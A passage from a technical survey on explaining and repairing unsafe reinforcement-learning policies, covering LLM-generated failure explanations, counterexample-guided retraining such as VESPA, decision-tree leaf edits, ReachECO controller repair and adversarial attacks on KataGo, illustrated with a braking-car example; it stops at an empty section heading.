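The numbers are the probabilities of each violation. The suggestions helped in all four cases, but in three of them the policy's second choice did equally well without any explanation. The second verification therefore tests the suggested action, not the reason given for it. Gross and Spieker reviewed 44 explanations of energy failures themselves and considered about three quarters sensible, but acknowledged that this judgement may be subjective. The results also depended on the wording of the task description. With a more specific description, the probability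 of running out of energy fell to 0.265 instead of 0.406.

The method considers only the last decision before a violation. For the braking car, that decision is to brake at (0,3), which is correct. The method would still prompt the language model to explain what was wrong with it, and a fluent answer would describe a mistake the policy did not make.

Having all the relevant information doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) tested two language models on a robot whose decisions follow a tree of explicit rules. The prompts contained everything needed to work out why the robot acted as it did, but even the larger model rarely identified the correct cause. The paper attributes this to the models' difficulty in linking causes to later effects.

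*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) introduces a more objective test. A model checker calculates exact answers to questions such as which action is best, which is worst, and whether the goal is still reachable. Gross and Spieker then asked language models the same questions in seven small environments, mostly in states where they expected the questions to be hard.

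Qwen3.5 averaged 0.85, Gemma 4 31B 0.70 and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B 0.43, compared with 0.51 for random answers. Even Qwen3.5's performance varied widely, and on a scheduling task it scored only 0.59, against 0.53 for random answers. Across all the models, the hardest questions were whether a group of states contained one from which the goal was unreachable, and which action was worst. Locating a fault requires similar judgements, so a model could easily give a fluent explanation of a failing trace that identifies the wrong step as the fault.

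Even a high score would not show that a language model can explain a policy's choice. The questions are about the environment, and a language model given only a description of the task and the failure has no access to the policy's weights or training history. It could correctly explain why accelerating at (7,3) is dangerous without knowing why the network accelerates there. Gross and Spieker therefore treat correct answers as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

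A language model may also repeat what it has read about a well-known benchmark. The 2024 cleaning-robot study used a private environment to prevent this. *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, a later study by Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, raises the same concern in its title and examines how the prompt, the model and the description of the environment affect explanations of failures. It uses measures such as coherence and helpfulness, which can't replace a check against the environment because a coherent and helpful explanation can still be false.

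### Misread specifications and traces

Sometimes the policy's action is acceptable and the specification is wrong. Engineers usually collect requirements in ordinary language and then translate them into formulas. According to *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), this translation requires considerable skill in formal methods. Language models can help, but they make errors, so a person still has to check the result.

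That check assumes people can understand the formula. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes signal temporal logic as suitable for interpretable models, partly because its formulas are easy to convert into natural language. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023) tested how well people, including some with no training in formal methods, could use such specifications to judge whether a system was safe and would reach its goal. It concluded that temporal-logic specifications are not inherently easy to interpret, and that experts in formal methods overestimate how well people understand them.

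A formula can be easy to translate but hard to understand fully. "If the agent enters the activation cell, it must later visit the reset cell" is clear, but readers can easily overlook that an agent satisfies it by never entering the activation cell. Showing the people who wrote the specification several runs, including some that satisfy it in unexpected ways, can reveal such misunderstandings.

Traces can also be hard to read, especially when their states are long lists of numbers. Le and colleagues label groups of states with short descriptions and estimates of risk. In one of their counterexamples, an agent starts near the border, moves northeast to a group whose label includes "near the start", and then moves east into a danger zone. The estimated risk rises from −0.5 to 0.99 and then to 1. The labels show where the danger increased, but they don't explain why the policy turned east.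 They can also mislead if the recorded data omit important transitions.

For the braking car, whoever specified "never crash" may want a stricter version that counts touching the wall at speed 3 as a crash. The acceleration at (7,3) would still be a fault under that version, and why the policy chose it would still be unknown.

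## Retraining a policy on its counterexamples

Once a counterexample shows where a policy fails, the obvious remedy is to train it more there. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) describe counterexample-guided repair as a loop that finds violations, changes the model to remove them and searches again. Repairing a policy usually means training it on further episodes and choosing where on the failing trace they should begin.

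### How far back to begin

The violating state is a useless starting point for retraining, because nothing the policy does afterwards can undo the violation. The two states before the braking car's crash are also useless, because the car can no longer avoid crashing.

| Steps back from the crash | Training starts at | What the policy can learn there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 3) | nothing useful, because every action leads to a crash |
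| 2 | (3, 4) | nothing useful, for the same reason |
| 3 | (7, 3) | to brake or coast instead of accelerating |
| 4 | (10, 2) | to avoid (7, 3), or to act differently on reaching it |

Going back three steps reaches the fault. Going back further also works, but the episodes then include more decisions unrelated to the crash. Fault analysis would give the right number of steps, but a cruder rule is often good enough for training because starting a little too early only wastes some simulation.

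*CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several depths for a simulated driving policy that makes ten decisions a second. The failures came from simulation instead of a verifier. A drive scores zero if the car misses its goal, causes a collision or leaves the road, and otherwise earns up to 100 points for comfort and lane-keeping. The original policy averaged 58.5. Retrying failed drives from 10, 30 and 50 decisions before the failure raised the average to 62.8, 65.2 and 64.6, respectively. Choosing the depth separately for each failure gave the best result, 66.6.

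To choose it, they used the critic, a second network that estimates the future reward from each state. If V_max is the highest estimate in a window before the failure and V_f is the estimate at the failure, the threshold is

V_thr = V_max − ρ(V_max − V_f).

With ρ = 0.5, the threshold is halfway between the two. The retry begins at the latest stored state whose estimate reaches it. Suppose a critic gave the car estimates of 0.9 at (10,2), 0.8 at (7,3), 0.1 at (3,4) and 0 at the crash. The threshold would be 0.45, and the retry would correctly begin at (7,3). But this works only if the estimates drop at the fault. A critic that predicted this policy perfectly would already give (10,2) a low estimate, since the policy always crashes from there.

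### The VESPA loop

The verifier of König and colleagues is one part of VESPA, which alternates verification with training:

1. Verify the policy from all its start states. Stop if the proof succeeds.
2. Otherwise, take the violating part of each region that the verifier returns and walk it back in time, undoing the recorded actions from the latest to the earliest.
3. Train the policy further, starting a share p of the episodes in the regions from step 2 and the rest in ordinary start states.
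4. Verify the new policy. Keep it if the result meets the acceptance rule, and otherwise discard it and train the old one again with a different random seed. Repeat until a proof succeeds or the rounds run out.

For the car, undoing an action means adding the current speed back to the distance and then reversing the change in speed. Repeating this from (−2,2) gives (0,3), (3,4) and then (7,3).

The start states for training come from the mixture

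D_mix = (1 − p) · D₀ + (p / |B|) · Σ U(b), summed over all regions b in B,

where D₀ is the ordinary start distribution, B is the set of walked-back regions, |B| is their number, and U(b) draws a state uniformly from region b. Every region gets the same share of episodes, however small it is. The ordinary starts are there to keep the policy from forgetting what it already does well. König and colleagues set p to 0.5.

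The car passes through (7,3) from only one of its nine starts, so if ordinary training chose each start equally often, one episode in nine would reach the fault. With p = 0.5 and (7,3) as the only region in B, half of the episodes would begin there and another eighteenth would pass through it, for a total of five in nine. The advantage is much larger when a failure is so rare that ordinary training might never encounter it.

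König and colleagues looked back 10 steps for CartPole and 200 for MountainCarContinuous, where the car must reach the hilltop in time. They chose 10 after trying 2, 6, 10 and 14 on separate policies. They fixed 200 in advance because a missed deadline shows only at the end of the run, and the mistake could lie anywhere before it. Looking back 200 steps always leads to the start, so on this task VESPA just trains the policy more from the start positions that the verifier could not prove safe.

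Each round trains the policy for 100,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. An episode that starts partway through a run lasts only as long as the run had left.

### How much the counterexamples added

More training alone might have improved the policies, so König and colleagues also ran the loop with p = 0, where every episode began in an ordinary start state. The two loops otherwise had the same settings, the same amount of training per round and the same rule for accepting new policies.

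| Measure | Original policies | VESPA | Same loop without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: mean verified steps, out of 200 | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| CartPole: mean return, out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| MountainCarContinuous: runs proved safe, out of 60 | 0 | 53 | 46 |
| MountainCarContinuous: mean return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On CartPole, the loop without counterexamples achieved about three quarters of VESPA's gain. Besides further training, its rounds included a verifier that rejected policies that had become worse and a 100-point penalty for reaching an unsafe state. Both loops used this penalty, but the original training did not. Either the rejections or the penalty could account for part of the gain.

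The counterexamples mainly sped up progress. VESPA reached a mean of at least 85.1 verified steps after two rounds, while the other loop needed ten rounds. After three rounds, VESPA was ahead in 26 of 48 paired runs and behind in 5. The later results are harder to compare because verification ran out of memory in 40 of the VESPA runs and 26 of the others, which leaves only lower bounds on the number of verified steps for those policies. No CartPole policy was proved safe for all 200 steps.

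The number of verified steps also depends on how easy a policy is to analyse. A tree that switches between actions less often produces fewer pieces for the verifier to track, so some of the increase may come from simpler rather than safer behaviour. Training on the CartPole counterexamples helped even though many of them were spurious, perhaps because states near a false alarm are often near a real failure too.

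VESPA's CartPole policies lost more return than those trained without counterexamples. Some lost a great deal, but the median return was still 492, so at least half lost very little. König and colleagues suggest that the cause is that training episodes ended at step 200, while the return counts up to 500 steps. Both loops had this limit, so it can't explain the difference by itself. VESPA's mid-run episodes were even shorter, which could have made the problem worse, but no experiment tested this.

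On MountainCarContinuous, the verifier could initially prove that the car reached the goal in time from an average of 55.7% of the start regions. In 42 of the 60 pairs, both loops produced a policy that was safe from every start. Only VESPA succeeded in 11 pairs, and only the other loop in 4. Where both succeeded, VESPA needed 2.2 rounds on average and the other loop needed 2.7.

Half of these runs started from trees with their redundant branches removed, which doesn't change the policy's actions but gives training fewer branches to adjust. VESPA produced 26 proofs from the pruned trees and 27 from the full trees, while the other loop produced 25 and 21. König and colleagues found no systematic effect of pruning, so the larger gap on the full trees may be chance, and so may some of VESPA's overall seven-run advantage.

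Together, the two experiments support starting some episodes near known failures. They also show that a retraining method needs a baseline with the same extra training, because in a before-and-after comparison the whole gain would have seemed to come from the counterexamples.

### Other ways to learn from a failure

Earlier methods used counterexamples to change other parts of the training process. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021), in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, corrected the policy's actions near the point of failure. They searched for failing runs and trained a helper policy on episodes that began before each violation. They then moved the original policy towards the helper's actions on those runs, using small updates to change its other behaviour as little as possible.

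Trainify, a 2022 method that König and colleagues discuss, changes which states the policy can distinguish. It divides the state space into cells and trains a network on the cells instead of exact states. If verification fails, it splits the cells where the violation occurred into smaller ones and trains again. Suppose one cell contained every distance from 3 to 11 at speed 3. The car would have to brake throughout the cell, because braking is the only safe action at (3,3). Smaller cells would let it brake near the wall and accelerate farther away.

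In *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, Ji and Filieri (2023) try to prevent accidents during training itself. Their agent explores the real environment until its safety violations become too frequent. It then trains offline in small models built from counterexamples, where it replays recorded moves and receives a penalty whenever it reaches an unsafe state, before returning to the real environment. The penalties discourage dangerous actions without forbidding any.

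In four navigation tasks, this raised the share of safe exploration compared with standard learning, for example from 0.299 to 0.572 in a grid world and from 0.681 to 0.775 in a simulated Mars landscape. Ji and Filieri report that violations fell by 40.3% on average, but that figure matches the average relative rise in the safety rate. In the same results, violations fell by about 29%. The agent's reward on the Mars task also fell, from 0.947 to 0.86.

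During a repair, checking whether a changed policy still fails from the known counterexamples means simulating those runs again, which takes a lot of computation. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) proposes replacing some of that simulation with a safety critic, a network that predicts how close a run will come to a violation. For the car, the critic would estimate the smallest distance to the wall over the whole run, which is −2 for the run starting from (10,2). Training would then change the policy until the critic predicted a safe run from every known counterexample.

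The critic can be wrong, so Boetius and Leue repair it as well. They first train it to recognise the known counterexamples as unsafe, then use it to change the policy, and repeat both steps until the real runs are safe. They have not tested the method in experiments.

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification*, Raviv, Vistuch and colleagues (2026) use the verifier's counterexamples during the original training to correct the policy whenever it fails. They report up to 70% fewer training episodes in tests that included FrozenLake and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

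### When another attempt is not enough

An earlier start helps only if the policy then tries something different. Wei and colleagues trained their driving policy by self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the cars. After 100 billion training steps, most of its remaining failures were timeouts, often because the car kept waiting for a gap in the traffic. An extra input sets the policy's driving style, which ranges from cautious to aggressive.

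They returned each failed drive to an earlier state and retried it in five styles. A retry counted as a success only if the car reached its goal without leaving the road or colliding, and caused no new or earlier accident for any other vehicle. They then repeated the best retry with fresh random choices to check that its success wasn't luck. If it succeeded again, they trained the policy to imitate it in its normal style. About 41% of the starting points gave an acceptable retry, and 88% of the selected retries passed the repeat.

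One of their comparisons, similar to VESPA's restarts, restarted the car eight decisions before the failure and continued ordinary PPO training in the original style. On a set of 1,000 difficult traffic situations, this policy scored 58.5, no better than the 58.7 from the same amount of ordinary training. The full method scored 66.6, but only 59.8 without the change of style.

VESPA's tasks probably made exploration easier. CartPole has only two actions, so a policy with some randomness soon tries both. Merging into traffic may require several seconds of consistently bolder driving, which a few random changes are unlikely to produce.

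### Lost skills and new failures

All of a policy's actions depend on the same weights, so training on one failure can change its behaviour in other states. For example, the car could learn to brake in every state. It would avoid crashing from all nine starts but never get close to the wall.

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta compared four ways of training and counted how many failures a search could still find.

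| Task | Ordinary training with a safety penalty | Training only on counterexamples | Training on ordinary runs and counterexamples | Small updates to the original policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 179 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 89 | 102 | 0 | 89 |
| Two-legged walker | 45 | 145 | 41 | 0 |
| Lunar lander | 42 | 18 | 5 | 0 |

Training only on counterexamples produced failures that the original policies did not have. On the walker, it more than tripled the count in the first column. Adding ordinary runs lowered the number of failures in every task, which supports keeping half of the episodes at ordinary starts, as VESPA does.

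The paper's text reports no failures after the small updates, but the last column shows 89 for the pendulum, so one of the two must be a mistake. The zeros in that column come from a search limited to 200 tests, which can't prove that no failures remain.

Wei and colleagues checked directly for lost skills by grouping the difficult situations by how the original policy had performed. Their method fixed 45.9% of the timeouts, compared with 4.9% for continued ordinary training. But it failed in 4.9% of the cases that the original policy had completed, compared with 3.7% for ordinary training.

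Collisions showed a similar trade-off. The car caused a collision in 3.75% of cases before the extra training, 2.57% after the full method and 2.17% after ordinary training. The more aggressive driving after the full method resolved many timeouts, but it also meant a smaller drop in collisions than ordinary training produced.

### Loops that may never finish

If the loop ends with a proof of safety, the policy is safe in the model. But the loop may never end, because each repair can leave another counterexample.

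The car's retraining loop has to end if each round fixes every known counterexample, because each new counterexample must come from a start state that has not failed before, and there are only nine start states. If start states are real-valued, there are infinitely many of them, so the loop may never end.

Boetius and colleagues studied the question for models that make a single decision. The aim is to find weights θ that keep some cost J(θ) low, such as the error on ordinary data, while satisfying f(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every permitted input x. The loop works with only the N counterexamples found so far:

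minimise J(θ) subject to f(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

After each solution, the verifier looks for another violation and adds it to the list.

In their simplest example, the model has one weight, θ, and must satisfy θ − x ≥ 0 for every x from 0 to 1, while keeping θ as close to 0 as possible. The answer is θ = 1. A verifier that returns the worst violation finds x = 1 immediately, and the next repair solves the problem.

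Now suppose the verifier stops at the first violation it finds and happens to return 1/6. The repair raises θ to 1/6. The next counterexamples are 1/4, 3/10, 1/3, and so on, following the sequence 1/2 − 1/(N + 2). Every counterexample is real and every repair removes it, but θ never even reaches 1/2.

| Model | Permitted inputs | Counterexample returned | Does the loop always finish? |
|---|---|---|---|
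| Linear model | bounded, with flat sides | the worst | yes |
| Single neuron | a box | the worst, at a corner | yes |
| Neural network | bounded | the worst | unknown |
| Neural network | unbounded | the worst | no |
| Any of these | any | any violation | no |

The two positive results assume a linear specification. In both, the worst violation can always be found at one of the input set's finitely many corners. A neural network's worst violation can lie anywhere inside the set and can move after each repair.

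In practice, stopping at the first violation caused little trouble. Boetius and colleagues repaired image classifiers, ACAS Xu networks and other models, using both verifiers that stop at the first violation and verifiers that search for the worst one. Searching for the worst violation often saved some rounds, but on the larger networks each search took so long that the repair was usually slower overall. They also repaired an image classifier faster by starting with a fast search that can't prove safety and using the verifier only at the end.

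In reinforcement learning, further training may not remove even the known counterexamples. In Boetius and Leue's method, a second repair could also undo the first. After the first repair, the critic trains only on the new policy's failures and may forget the old ones. It could then wrongly rate the original policy as safe, and the next repair could restore that policy. To prevent this, Boetius and Leue propose keeping the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data.

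VESPA limits the number of rounds to avoid looping forever, and it never accepts a policy that does worse in verification. It can still stall at a policy that its further training does not improve.

### Go programs and new opponents

The board game Go is a demanding test of repeated retraining. KataGo, an open-source program, plays far better than any human, yet researchers trained an opponent that beat a 2022 version of it in 97% of games. The opponent won mostly by capturing large ring-shaped groups of stones that KataGo failed to protect, a danger that human amateurs can easily learn to see.

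KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions like those in the attack, much as VESPA starts episodes near its counterexamples. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that this made KataGo immune to the original opponent, but that the opponent won again after further training. This took more computation than attacking an unprotected version, so it seemed possible that much more defensive training would eventually make attacks require too much computation to be practical.

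Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested versions of KataGo with more than twice as much of this training. A new opponent beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games with a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't legally recapture. The developer added positions from this attack and from another ring attack to the training. A further ring attack then beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move, compared with the roughly 64 it needs to play at a superhuman level.

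They also trained a defender and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The final defender lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers it had trained on. But the next attacker, trained with about a quarter of the defender's computation, won 42% of games at 65,536 steps of search. Another attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation and never against the intermediate defenders, won 81% at 512 steps.

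Nearly all of these attacks used the same idea with different arrangements of stones. The differences look minor to people, but the defenders had apparently learned to recognise particular arrangements instead of the general danger. Giving KataGo a different type of neural network did not remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that mostly plays against itself encounters too little variety.

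An opponent that adapts to each repair is a harder test than a fixed wall. The Go programs also had no verifier that could check every game, so each round of retraining dealt only with attacks already found. A retrained policy can therefore handle all its old counterexamples and still have the same weakness. Even if the car no longer crashes from (10,2) after retraining, someone still has to verify the other eight starts again, including those that were safe before.

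## Changing only the faulty decisions

Retraining adjusts the whole policy to correct a few decisions, so it can spoil decisions that were already right. In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) retrained a policy that plays Super Mario Bros. on examples of safe play near its failures. In the game's fourth level, the first round of retraining fixed most of the known failures but caused new ones elsewhere, and the policy became less safe overall. After a second round, one test still failed in three of five runs.

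The alternative is to edit the policy directly, so that it acts differently where it was at fault and as before everywhere else. Written as an optimisation problem, the task is to find a policy π′ that

minimises the difference between π′ and π, subject to π′(s) ≠ π(s) for every known fault (s, π(s)).

The difference between the original and repaired policies could be measured by the number of states in which the action changes, the size of those changes, or the change in the policy's parameters. The smallest repair by one measure may not be the smallest by another.

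### Removing a trace or removing a fault

The braking car's policy has one fault, the acceleration at (7,3). Each row of this table changes a single decision on the failing trace.

| Edit | Run from (10, 2) | Nine permitted starts | Run from (10, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| brake at (7, 3) | (7, 3), (5, 2), (4, 1), (4, 0) | all safe | (7, 3), (5, 2), (4, 1), (4, 0) |
| brake at (10, 2) | (9, 1), (7, 2), (4, 3), (2, 2), (1, 1), (1, 0) | all safe | (7, 3), (3, 4), (0, 3), (−2, 2): crash |
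| coast at (0, 3) | (7, 3), (3, 4), (0, 3), (−3, 3): crash | one crash | (7, 3), (3, 4), (0, 3), (−3, 3): crash |

Changing the action at (0,3) doesn't prevent the crash, because every action there leads to one. Braking at (10,2) removes the trace, and the edited policy passes verification because none of the other eight starts leads to (7,3). But the car would still accelerate if it reached (7,3). A car that starts at (10,4), outside the permitted set, brakes correctly into (7,3) and then crashes. Braking at (7,3) removes the fault, so the car stops safely from both (10,2) and (10,4).

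The proof for the policy that brakes at (10,2) is still correct because it covers only the nine permitted starts. The remaining fault matters if someone later extends the start set or if a disturbance missing from the model pushes the car into (7,3).

Fault analysis can also suggest what the policy should do instead. When the iPI algorithm of Schmalz and Jain starts from the tested policy, it often finds a similar policy that is safe. The safe policy provides a list of better actions for the states reachable from one starting point. Someone still has to build these actions into the trained policy, and the difficulty depends on the kind of policy.

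### Editing the leaves of decision trees

Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, repair policies made up of several decision trees. Each tree applies yes-or-no tests to the state until it reaches a leaf, which holds one number per action. The policy adds up each action's numbers across the trees and takes the available action with the highest total. Its choice in any state therefore depends on only one leaf per tree, whereas any weight in a neural network may affect the choice.

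Suppose the totals at (7,3) are 5 for accelerating, 4 for braking and 1 for coasting. Lowering the number for accelerating by slightly more than 1 in any one of the leaves makes the car brake. When there are many faults, a solver looks for the smallest total change that corrects them all:

minimise Σ |ν′(l, a) − ν(l, a)| over all leaves l and actions a,

subject to, for every fault (s, a), Σ ν′(l, a) < max over b ≠ a of Σ ν′(l, b).

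Here ν(l, a) is the original number for action a in leaf l, and ν′(l, a) is the new one. The sums in the second line run over the leaves that state s reaches. Each constraint requires some other action to have a higher total than the faulty one.

Editing a leaf changes the decision in every other state that reaches it. This can correct similar mistakes that nobody has found yet, but it can also change good decisions. For example, the car might stop accelerating at (7,2), where accelerating is safe.

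Sometimes no choice of numbers satisfies all the constraints. If two states reach the same leaves in every tree, the policy must choose the same action in both. If there are only two actions, it can't satisfy constraints that forbid the first in one state and the second in the other. The method then adds a tree that separates the two states. Its numbers all start at zero, so the policy doesn't change until the solver edits them.

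### The debugging loop

Cascioli and colleagues combine these edits with testing and verification:

1. Simulate the policy, choosing random outcomes that bring it closer to failure. This is called fuzzing.
2. Find the faults on the failing runs.
3. If there are new faults, edit the policy to avoid them and all earlier ones, then return to step 1.
4. If there are none, run a verifier. Stop if it proves the policy safe. Otherwise, take its counterexample to step 2.

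The edit forbids the faulty action without checking that its replacement is safe. Suppose a different policy accelerated at (4,3), where braking is the only safe action. The edit might make it coast instead, which leads to (1,3) and then to a crash. The next round would find this second fault and forbid coasting as well, leaving only braking. The loop never lifts an earlier ban, so the policy can't return to accelerating.

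If the model has finitely many states, there are only finitely many decisions to forbid, so the loop has to end. Cascioli and colleagues prove that it ends with a safe policy if four further conditions hold:

- A safe policy exists from every start state.
- Fuzzing has some chance of producing every possible run.
- Fault analysis finds every fault on a failing run, and the verifier always reaches a correct verdict.
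- Time and memory are unlimited.

If some starting state has no safe policy, the verifier can return a failing run with no fault to correct, so the implementation stops. The proof doesn't extend to infinite state spaces, where fault analysis and verification may never finish.

### Results in 13 domains

Cascioli and colleagues tested the loop on the 13 domains that Jain and colleagues had used for fault analysis. They trained ensembles of 20 trees to imitate neural-network policies. For each task, they measured the share of start states from which the policy could fail. They followed every possible run when they could and otherwise sampled 100 runs per start state. They used different start states for repair and evaluation unless a task had too few.

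The main results cover 21 versions of the tasks. Two produced no repaired policy because the solver ran out of time or fault analysis ran out of memory. The share of unsafe starts fell in 18 of the other 19, and in the remaining one no policy could be safe. The share reached zero in 14 versions, and verifiers proved six of those policies safe. For the other eight, verification ran out of time or memory, so the policies may still fail from starts that the evaluation did not include.

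For comparison, the researchers used penalty trees to forbid the same faults. A penalty tree lowers one action's total in exactly one state, so it can't affect any other decision.

| Task | Faults | Unsafe starts: original | Leaf edits | Penalty trees | Goal reached: original | Leaf edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block-stacking, first version | 1 | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 92.0% | 77.7% |
| Block-stacking, second version | 15 | 1.3% | 0% | 0.9% | 91.8% | 37.3% |
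| Airbus logistics, medium | 2,574 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 69.4% | 100% |
| Truck on a one-way line, large | 11,349 | 100% | 1.2% | 95.3% | 0% | 98.8% |
| Truck on an icy two-way line, small | 989 | 100% | 0% | 99.2% | 17.2% | 13.8% |
| Car following another car | 2,224 | 22.4% | 0% | 22.4% | 77.6% | 100% |

On the large one-way line, penalty trees for 11,349 faults left the policy unsafe from 95.3% of the starts. Editing the leaves instead reduced this to 1.2%. The comparison somewhat favours the leaf edits, because the loop collected the faults from successive leaf-edited policies. Even so, correcting one exact state at a time does little to make the policy safe when there are so many states.

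The first block-stacking task shows the opposite risk. The loop found only one fault, and a penalty tree corrected it without reducing how often the policy reached its goal. The leaf edit also corrected the fault, but the policy then reached the goal in 77.7% of runs instead of 92.0%, because it began to act in cycles. Making the smallest change to the leaf values therefore does not always change the policy's behaviour the least.

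Cascioli and colleagues say that repair made the policy reach its goal less often only in block-stacking, but the rate also fell slightly on the small icy two-way line. In three other versions, repair made the policy safer, but it never reached its goal before or after the repair.

Fuzzing alone, without the verifier, led to the same share of unsafe starts in every version except the small icy two-way line, where the share stayed at 29.3% instead of falling to zero. Only the logistics tasks needed new trees. The solver made all its edits in 25 seconds or less in most versions, but it took 45 hours on the medium logistics task and ran out of time on the largest.

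### Repairing a failed reachability proof

Fault analysis starts from single failing runs, whereas a verifier for continuous states often returns regions. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, introduce ReachECO, which repairs a controller directly from such a failed proof. The controller divides the state space into a finite number of cells and takes the same action throughout each cell. ReachECO changes the actions of individual cells:

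1. Calculate boxes that contain every state the controller can reach at each step. Stop when the action taken from a box could lead to a failed state, or to one already proved unsafe.
2. Search for another action from that box that avoids failure for one step. If there is none, go back to the box before it and search for actions that avoid failure for two steps, and so on.
3. Record all the safe options from this search. Then choose one action per cell that satisfies every record so far and stays close to the original controller.
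4. Return to the earliest step that the changes affect and continue the calculation from there.

On the car's failing run, the calculation stops at (0,3), where every action leads to a crash. Going back to (3,4) doesn't help. At (7,3), both braking and coasting allow three more steps without a crash, so ReachECO would change this action and keep the one at (10,2). By going back only as far as necessary, it finds the fault without a separate analysis.

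The car can take three safe steps and still have no safe fourth step. For example, braking at (7,3), accelerating at (5,2) and braking at (2,3) takes it to (0,2), where a crash is unavoidable. If ReachECO chose these actions, it would find the new failure in its forward calculation and start another search.

Records from different failures can also conflict. This doesn't happen with the car, because braking is safe wherever any action is. But if a cell contains positions on both sides of an obstacle's centre, one record might require steering left there and another steering right. ReachECO then looks further back along the runs for an earlier change of course. If the records still conflict at the start states, it returns "unknown".

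After a successful proof, ReachECO keeps its edits only in the cells that the repaired controller can visit, so if a repair made the car avoid (7,3), the faulty acceleration there could remain. Like the policy that brakes at (10,2), the repaired controller would be correct for the permitted starts but could fail from others.

### What ReachECO guarantees

Kresse and colleagues prove three properties of the procedure:

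- **Soundness.** If ReachECO returns a controller, no run from the start set reaches a failed state within the verified number of steps. If the reachable boxes stop covering new states, the proof holds for runs of any length. This assumes that the boxes contain every state the modelled system can reach, including states between two decisions.
- **Termination.** ReachECO always ends with a verified controller or "unknown". This assumes finitely many start boxes, cells, actions and steps, and a solver that finds a consistent choice of actions whenever one exists.
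- **Completeness.** If some controller with the same cells and actions passes the verifier's checks from every start box, ReachECO will return a safe one. This assumes that the search tries every action, which is impractical when there are many. A weaker version assumes only that it tries the actions of one controller that passes.

The process terminates because each new record rules out the controller that just failed, and there are finitely many controllers. This argument does not apply to retraining a network with real-valued weights, because the weights have infinitely many possible values.

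Completeness is relative to the verifier's approximation. A controller might be safe in the exact model and still fail the checks because the boxes are too large. ReachECO could then return "unknown" although a safe repair exists.

The repair also may not be minimal. Finding a minimal repair is NP-complete even for simpler finite problems, so ReachECO stops searching after 60 seconds and uses the best choice of actions it has found.

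### Cruise control

In the first case study, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that drives at constant speed. Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers, which caused collisions in 12.2% to 33.4% of sampled runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved that they would never collide from any permitted starting state. These states covered about 96% of the safe states in the range studied. Average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, mainly because the training reward heavily penalised collisions.

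When ReachECO was given the exact boundary of the unsafe region, it took about 2 seconds and changed the action in 8.2% of states. When it was given only the states that counted as collisions, it took 19 seconds and changed 12.6%. Some repairs in the second case required searching at least 11 steps ahead. Trying 11 different actions at every step would have taken too long, so the search tried only full braking.

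Most of the changes were close to the boundary of the unsafe region, where one would expect to find faults, even when ReachECO had to find that boundary itself.

Retraining changed many more decisions. One method retrained the same kind of controller on the failures the verifier found and on examples of the controller's earlier safe behaviour. It also produced provably safe controllers, but it required knowledge of the unsafe region and changed the action in 96.9% of states. Another method did not require this knowledge, but all five of its retrained controllers had collisions in tests.

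A method that adds small correcting networks to an ordinary neural network changed the decision in only 1.2% of states. But the original network was already safer than most of the five controllers, and the verifier couldn't check the repaired version.

### Spacecraft docking and obstacle avoidance

In Docking2D, a spacecraft has to approach a dock while obeying a speed limit that gets stricter as it comes closer. ReachECO verified three controllers until they docked, which took more than 850 steps. Their repairs differed greatly:

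| Controller | Sampled runs without a violation, before repair | Cells changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 0.25 hours |
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 0.38 hours |
| 3 | 75.9% | 3,309 | 1.09 hours |

For the third controller, the repair changed less than 0.001% of the cells. This percentage makes the repair look smaller than it was, because the total includes cells in which the spacecraft is already far above the speed limit. The repair also required a lot of hardware. These controllers run as circuits of small lookup tables, and the third one needed about 6,400 additional tables, compared with 2,048 in its trained layers. The additional tables do not change the controller's output in any other cell.

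Knowing which cells the spacecraft could reach kept the repair much smaller. Correcting every safe cell from which the controller might break the speed limit, including those the spacecraft could not reach, would have needed at least 120,000 more tables.

In Car2D, a car has to steer around two obstacles. The original controller had no violations in 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the repaired controller passed. The searches needed to look only one step ahead in 1,358 cases, two steps in 88 and three in 7.

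The sampled runs almost never visited some of the changed cells. Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that these edits may have prevented rare failures that sampling missed, or may have been needed only to pass verification because the verifier's boxes were too large. The successful proof doesn't show which, because it applies only to the repaired controller. Sampling many more runs of the original controller from its failing boxes could reveal a real failure.

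### Edits that answer false alarms

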